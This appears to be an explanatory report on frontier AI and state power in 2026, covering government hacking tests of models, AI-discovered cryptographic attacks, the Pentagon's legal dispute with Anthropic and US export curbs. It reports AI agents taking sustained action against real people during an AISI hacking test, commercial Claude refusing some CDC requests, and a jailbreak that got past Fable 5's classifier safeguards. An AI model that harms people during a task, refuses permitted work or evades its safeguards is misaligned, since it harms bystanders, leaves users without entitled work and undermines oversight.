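The result has important limits. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the testers ran the models without the safeguards that apply to public users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, and it had automatic defences but no security team, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so it is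 misleading to compare the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent on construction, as some news reports did.

The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some British company networks, though defenders could probably detect such attacks (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

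Simulated networks may also be easier than real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, at least double the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". If a state's best specialists still have a clear technical lead, it is probably on Elite-level problems, but no agency has published scores that would show whether they do.

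By September 2026, real attacks had not yet increased in line with the test scores. Software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Perhaps the safeguards and access rules were working, or attackers needed more time.

Government testing depends on the firms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can measure a closed model's capabilities only if the developer provides a version without safeguards. AISI also has to contain the models it tests. In August it disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. It stopped its highest-risk tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume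 most of its work.

### Senator Warner's account of Mythos and classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a test against the US government's networks. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems, "not in weeks, but in hours". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency had publicly confirmed this, and nobody had disclosed which systems the model entered.

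Warner's position gives him regular access to the NSA's director, so his account deserves some weight. But it is second-hand and omits most of the details needed to compare the exercise with AISI's tests. The public does not know how many systems the NSA chose, whether anyone was defending them or how much its staff helped the model.

What the exercise shows depends most on where the model started. Governments generally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so the testers may well have placed the model inside those networks. If so, the exercise showed that the inner defences were weak, which would help a spy or a disloyal employee, but not that a foreign hacker could get in from outside.

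Warner's account also does not show that Mythos is better than the NSA. The agency's own attackers might have broken into the same systems just as thoroughly, though his remark about weeks suggests they would have taken longer. If he is right, the strongest conclusion is that the NSA used a company's product and learned how vulnerable the systems it defends were.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

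Commercial models have also begun to do cryptanalysis, the traditional work of the NSA and GCHQ. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that Mythos Preview found.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use if anyone builds a large enough one. HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

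HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a simple lattice after a secret rotation, and anyone who can work out the rotation can forge signatures. An automorphism is a movement that leaves a lattice looking exactly as it did before, as a quarter turn does with squared paper. Earlier researchers had proved that finding an automorphism beyond the obvious ones would make an attack possible. They did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos Preview found one.

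The attack roughly halves the effective key length. If breaking a key used to take 2ⁿ steps, it now takes about 2^(n/2). For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. That is a reduction by a factor of

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶,

or about 67 million. The versions meant for real use are still far too hard to break. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

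The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the crucial idea work after another had rejected it as infeasible.

The second attack is on AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved an existing attack on the seven-round version.

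In that attack, the attacker first gets the target to encrypt a very large number of chosen messages, then works through the cipher from both ends towards the middle, storing partial results in a large table and looking for matches. In one stage of the earlier method, the attacker had to try 256 possible values. Mythos Preview devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model also found other ways to speed up the attack. Together, these changes made it 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures its running time.

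Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains on his blog Cryptography Engineering why the attack does not threaten anyone's data. The AES that people use has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length, and the attack works on only seven. Even against seven rounds, it takes about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations and requires the target to first encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. A machine that encrypted a billion billion messages a second would need about 1.3 million years to encrypt that many. Nobody can run the attack, so its speed can only be calculated on paper. Green calls it a modest improvement on work from 2013.

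Green takes the HAWK result more seriously. Anyone can run the attack on the small version and watch it recover a key, and he thinks NIST is now very unlikely to adopt the scheme. He finds it especially worrying that the model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy. Public-key schemes need neater mathematical structures, and too few people have studied these for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

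Mythos Preview later attacked a version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that had been reduced from 24 rounds to 13. The best earlier attack needed about 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

Anthropic's account also shows that limited expertise in cryptography slowed the company's work. At first, the model responded that nobody could improve on the known AES attacks, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to look for something new. It found the improved attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the attack was correct, partly because they were not cryptographers. A codebreaking agency employs people who could probably check such work faster. With access to the same model and a budget of $100,000, the agency might achieve more with the model than the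 firm that built it.

### The lattice papers of 30 November 2026

NIST has already adopted two lattice schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for signatures, to replace cryptography that a quantum computer could break. The attack on HAWK does not affect either of them. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results from an internal research version of Claude. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

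The attack would require a quantum computer beyond anything that engineers could build. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers that saw the papers before publication, found that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. If every atom in the observable universe had been a computer doing 10²⁷ operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed fewer than 10¹²⁵.

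Better hardware would therefore not make the attack practical without a much more efficient method. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether it could ever become good enough to break the standards. It found no new way for ordinary computers to break widely used lattice schemes, and no quantum improvement against schemes that use simpler, less structured lattices. This suggests that the risk comes from the extra structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA more efficient.

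The question matters now because spies can record encrypted messages and keep them until they can read them. ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, usually in combination with an older method. The panel and the NCSC both advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The panel also recommended that they use the strongest settings their systems support and combine schemes that depend on different kinds of mathematics.

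In November 2026, the new public evidence about ML-KEM's strength came from a company, though the NSA may well have studied ML-KEM as closely as it once studied DES.

### How long a lead over open models lasts

A firm loses control of a capability once somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. Any advantage that the firm, or a government with privileged access to its models, gains from having the capability first can last only until then.

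The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the American government, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek, using different tests, rated its model equal to American systems about two months older. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports both figures.

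A developer has an interest in choosing tests on which its model does well. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are closer to CAISI's figure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with an older closed model of similar ability and counts the months between their releases. On individual hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. The strongest open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

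The gap also depends on whether it is measured by first success or by reliable performance. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But on average it reached only step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

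On another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working exploits. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any program they chose, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A government that used Kimi K3 as a fallback would have had a tool that sometimes worked on easy networks but could not do the most valuable kind of exploit development.

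A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, succeeded every time. The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Until then, a state that loses access to the best closed models may be unable to do some things at all, and by the time open models catch up, closed models will probably have improved further.

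### The abilities that nobody measures

None of these tests includes the classified tools of the NSA, GCHQ or their rivals, so the tests can overstate the firms' lead over states.

GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography shows how misleading a comparison of published work can be. James Ellis of GCHQ had the basic idea in 1970 but no practical method. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one that was essentially the same as RSA. Rivest and two colleagues at MIT invented RSA independently in 1977. In 1974 another GCHQ colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman published two years later.

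Anyone judging by published papers in 1977 would have concluded that American universities led in cryptography, although GCHQ had discovered RSA about four years before they did. They also would not have known about differential cryptanalysis, which had been discovered but not published.

A frontier model would be harder to keep secret than Cocks's mathematical discovery, which needed only a good idea, because building one takes chips and a large staff. An agency could more easily take a commercial or open-weight model and improve it with secret data and its own experts' methods. It would then have better tools than the public tests suggest it has, but it would still depend on someone else's model.

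Governments' use of commercial models is also evidence. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and reports that it found and fixed several real problems. After the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, IBTimes UK reported that negotiations were under way to let spy agencies use Mythos again. An agency with something clearly better would have had less reason to want Mythos back, though it might still have wanted it to supplement its own tools or to learn what its opponents would soon be able to do.

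## What court and contract records show about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Agencies that buy AI seldom publish what they asked for or what the seller refused. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an exception because the company sued, and the government had to produce emails, draft clauses and the memorandum behind its decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes most of this material in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Many of the facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The government did not contradict them on the main technical points, although it had the experts and the motive to do so.

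### What Anthropic sold and what it could still control

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. A Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

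Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive hacking operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Any improvement meant training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use.

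Claude Gov was therefore more like software that a customer runs itself than like the hosted service Anthropic sells to the public. A government with enough bargaining power can evidently get a frontier model on terms that stop the seller from watching or interrupting the government's work, though it still depends on the seller for the next model.

### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

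Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

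Michael later said Anthropic had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably hear this as a demand to ask permission.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with and the second that its product was essential.

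Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

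### One designation under two laws

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how they led to separate lawsuits. (CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.)

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
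|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which court hears the challenge | A federal district court, here in San Francisco | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
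| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic and the designation under section 3252. The injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

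The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the two rulings together left Anthropic unable to work on Pentagon contracts and defence contractors unable to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Other agencies could still use Claude, and contractors could use it in their other work.

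### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The only official justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Michael warned in it that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In court, the government offered no evidence that the company could do this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

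The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" and did not really fear sabotage. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email of 4 March and the government's later interest in Mythos. She also found that Hegseth had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that the company did not meet section 3252's definition.

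Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good or bad reasons. On this reading, a company that shapes its model to refuse some tasks can be a supply chain risk even if it is honest, because the law looks at the company's conduct and ignores its motives. The company had argued that it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

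In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson interpreted the same word using the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive acts. Frazier (2026) makes a related argument from the law's history in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

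The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that it punished the company for publicly criticising the government.

The two courts differed partly because they were judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which Anthropic's refusal of a contract term could plausibly explain. Lin also had to consider a ban covering agencies with no military role and an order against private dealings unrelated to defence, which the refusal explains much less well. The government also weakened its case in her court by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter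 a model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms, which implied that accepting them would not have removed the danger.

Neither ruling is certain to last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expected on 20 November that the full court would agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The status of Lin's ruling is less clear. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported a month later that the ruling was still in effect. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the case as closed on the day Lin ruled,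 but a case can close in a district court and continue on appeal.

### Whether a supplier may limit what an army does

The government's best argument is about accountability to voters. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a critical technology is dangerous even if it intends no harm. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas gave a specific example of the danger, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

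Something like this had happened on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there seems to have suspected malice, but a military would not want to discover such a refusal during a battle.

Anthropic's best argument is that a firm may decline a sale without being punished for it. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Henderson had foreseen the same problem for Anthropic's replacement, which would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

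These arguments conflict less than the two sides' rhetoric did. The Pentagon can keep control of military decisions by buying from someone else, and Lin accepted that it was free to do so. It can also reasonably forbid contractors to build Claude into its weapons or networks, since a supplier's limits on use could otherwise constrain the military indirectly. But accountability to voters does not justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

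Accountability also does not settle what the rule on surveillance should be. "Any lawful use" leaves that to existing law, which Anthropic complained had fallen behind. Congress could have updated the law, which neither Hegseth nor Amodei had the authority to do.

### How much each side needed the other

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss Hegseth threatened was at least 20 times what the contract paid in an average year. Most of that loss would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and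 Drug Administration.

Anthropic made the estimate while asking a court for help, and Lin's injunction prevented a full test of it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth followed her injunction. In September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The threat was therefore large, but Anthropic did not give in. It may have expected to win in court, or it may have valued its reputation with staff and other customers more than the lost sales. It had also told the court that giving up the two prohibitions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. The bargaining example, in which a firm with enough to lose accepts a worse deal, left out principles, the courts and the chance that a public fight would attract sympathy.

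The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic varied with the task. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. In June the Pentagon said it had completed about two-thirds of its transition away from Anthropic. Its chief information officer had set 180 days for removing the products, and between about half and two-thirds of that time had passed, so the transition was on schedule or ahead. This suggests that other models could replace Claude in much of the Pentagon's ordinary work within months. However, the Pentagon was in litigation and had a reason to report good progress, and organisations usually move their easiest systems first.

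Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws, on 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit left the designation under the 2018 act in force. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin's order cites news reports from about that time indicating that the NSA had begun to deploy the model. Anthropic also reportedly placed engineers at the agency. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was starting to use a new Anthropic product while the rest of the department was under orders to remove the old ones.

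The government can offer a partial defence, since its phase-out period had not ended and searching code for flaws is less dangerous than using a model in combat. But a phase-out is meant for products already in use, and if officials had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, it would have been strange to install one at the NSA. Lin noted that the government had submitted no evidence to explain this.

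The NSA's adoption of Mythos is better evidence of dependence than anything officials said, because it contradicted the department's public position and was awkward for the department's lawyers. The adoption does not show how great the dependence was, particularly since Anthropic had committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

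On 5 June 2026, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It addresses the dispute's problems mainly through agencies' terms for buying AI.

NSPM-11 calls for agencies to use several vendors. This gives an agency a better alternative if it falls out with one vendor, but only if a second is ready before the dispute starts. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months, while the Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude. An agency that starts looking for a substitute after a dispute begins may therefore have to choose among firms that already have clearance. Having several vendors also helps less when only one is good at the task, and the NSA's interest in Mythos suggests this may happen for a few months at a time.

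A second clause requires that no firm be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval. This changed little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic already lacked that ability. The clause matters more for hosted models. An agency could enforce it by insisting on a copy that runs on government-controlled machines, or it could rely on the firm's promise to comply.

The clause cannot remove the influence that worried the D.C. Circuit, because the firm still decides how to train the next model. An agency can test and reject a new version, but it must then keep the old one while its opponents may be using something better. The need for approval could also delay a repair if the developer discovers that its model is leaking secrets or behaving dangerously.

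NSPM-11 also allows agencies to end a contract because of a firm's "pattern of conduct". This is a much milder penalty than a designation, since the firm loses only one customer, and it is close to what Lin said the Pentagon could have done in the first place. But it is hard to decide what counts as part of the pattern. Repeatedly missing deadlines clearly could, and repeatedly refusing tasks that the contract covers perhaps could too. Public criticism is more doubtful. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. A cautious firm might avoid public criticism without waiting for a court to decide.

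Agencies can obtain waivers of up to a year. Some flexibility is sensible because a rigid rule could force an agency to abandon its best defensive tool during an attack. But the supplier also learns from a waiver that the agency lacks a good substitute, which strengthens the supplier's position in price negotiations. A year is twice as long as Trump gave the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. It is also longer than the time by which open-weight models trail frontier models at security work, so an agency that used the year to prepare a fallback might find a tolerable one.

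NSPM-11 is a more promising way to gain leverage than the designation. Most of it improves the government's alternatives without threatening anyone's unrelated business, so it gives firms less reason to avoid military work. It also applies the same standards to every supplier, which fits the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. But it is a presidential memorandum rather than a statute, so a later president can revoke it without asking Congress.

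### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth's January instruction covered all new AI contracts, so other suppliers faced the same demand for "any lawful use". Hegseth had told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

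OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a technical "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the agreement. He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his description is weak evidence of what the contract contained.

Anthropic wanted a written prohibition that it could neither monitor nor enforce by technical means. A safety layer, if it can block requests, might stop a prohibited use, but it might also stop a legitimate operation by mistake. Such a mistake would be closer to the failure Katsas described than anything Anthropic could do to Claude Gov after delivery. If the Pentagon accepted such a layer from OpenAI, it probably objected less to the risk of interruption than to Anthropic, as a supplier, claiming the right to forbid certain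 uses.

A group of employees at Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. They had reason to worry, because their own employers might one day object to a use that the Pentagon considered lawful.

### Rules made by contract

Both sides are open to the objection that a contract between an agency and a supplier is a poor way to decide whether the state may use AI to watch its citizens, because legislators and the public rarely see the terms. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons by private email for three months. Outsiders can read about those drafts because the talks failed. If Michael had been right on 4 March that the two sides were "very close", they might have signed a compromise on mass surveillance that few people outside the Pentagon and the company would ever have read.

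Section 3252 gives Congress a small role by requiring the defense secretary to notify certain committees. The secretary must also determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth notified the committees by letter after he had publicly announced his decision, and according to Lin's order, the letters did not describe what other measures the Pentagon had considered.

Contractual rules also last only as long as the contract. Anthropic's two prohibitions applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could escape them by changing supplier. Even while they applied, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing, and would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from an official who chose to disclose it. The telegraph companies in the SHAMROCK affair had similarly lacked knowledge of what the government was doing.

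The two sides can write a contract in weeks, while Congress may take years to pass a law or never pass one, and the people who build a model know things about its failures that legislators do not. A supplier's prohibition can be a useful stopgap for a use that the law does not yet address. But it gives an unelected private company a say over public policy, and an "any lawful use" clause lets an official remove that limit without replacing it. A statute on AI surveillance that allowed inspectors to examine classified systems would bind every supplier and stay in force when contracts changed.

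### What one dispute can establish about leverage

Although it is only one case, the dispute shows that a frontier developer can refuse its own government's terms, endure an attempt to cut it off from much of its market, and remain a supplier that parts of the same government want. It also shows that a government can threaten a firm with losses far greater than the value of their contract, and that the courts may block some of the government's measures and allow others.

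The dispute cannot show how often firms will resist. Anthropic had large commercial revenues, investors and a product that was briefly ahead of its rivals. A company that depended on defence contracts might have signed immediately. The public also hears mostly about refusals, because a developer that quietly accepts a demand does not sue, so the known cases probably make firms look more willing to resist than they are.

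The administration's part in the outcome is just as hard to generalise. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and betrayal. Another administration might have wanted the same contract term but bought a different model if Anthropic refused. The dispute would then have shown much less about coercion and more about whether the Pentagon's other suppliers were good enough.

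The dispute's effect on later negotiations may depend on the full D.C. Circuit. If the September ruling stands, developers that openly limit what their models will do for the Pentagon will have to consider that the limits themselves could justify a designation. Some will then drop their limits, and others may decide it is safest never to let the Pentagon depend on them.

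## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to two models

While the Pentagon was still removing Anthropic's older models, the Commerce Department stopped the company's two newest ones in a single evening. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was a natural experiment in how much leverage a state has over a model that runs on a company's computers, although it lasted only 18 days and Anthropic was already suing the administration.

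### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 was the less restricted version for a small group of vetted defenders. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

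Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

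In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic had no quick way to check which of its users were foreign persons. An internet address may show which country a user is in, but not their nationality, and one business account can serve thousands of employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was turning off both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

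On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list covered major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

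### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Both sides' accounts begin with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In this version, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to the export order as a last resort when the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Lutnick's letter cited a related risk, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

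Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that the company complained of getting a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details from officials. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it had exposed as minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written after two weeks of testing, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, according to the paper.

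Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. It tunes them to block many harmless requests as well, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can get into this margin without giving an attacker much help, and Anthropic put Amazon's finding in that category. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious because it would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but nobody had found one for Fable 5.

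The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. The company named the models it had used for comparison, while the government published no evidence. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI would have had good reason to say so publicly if it disagreed.

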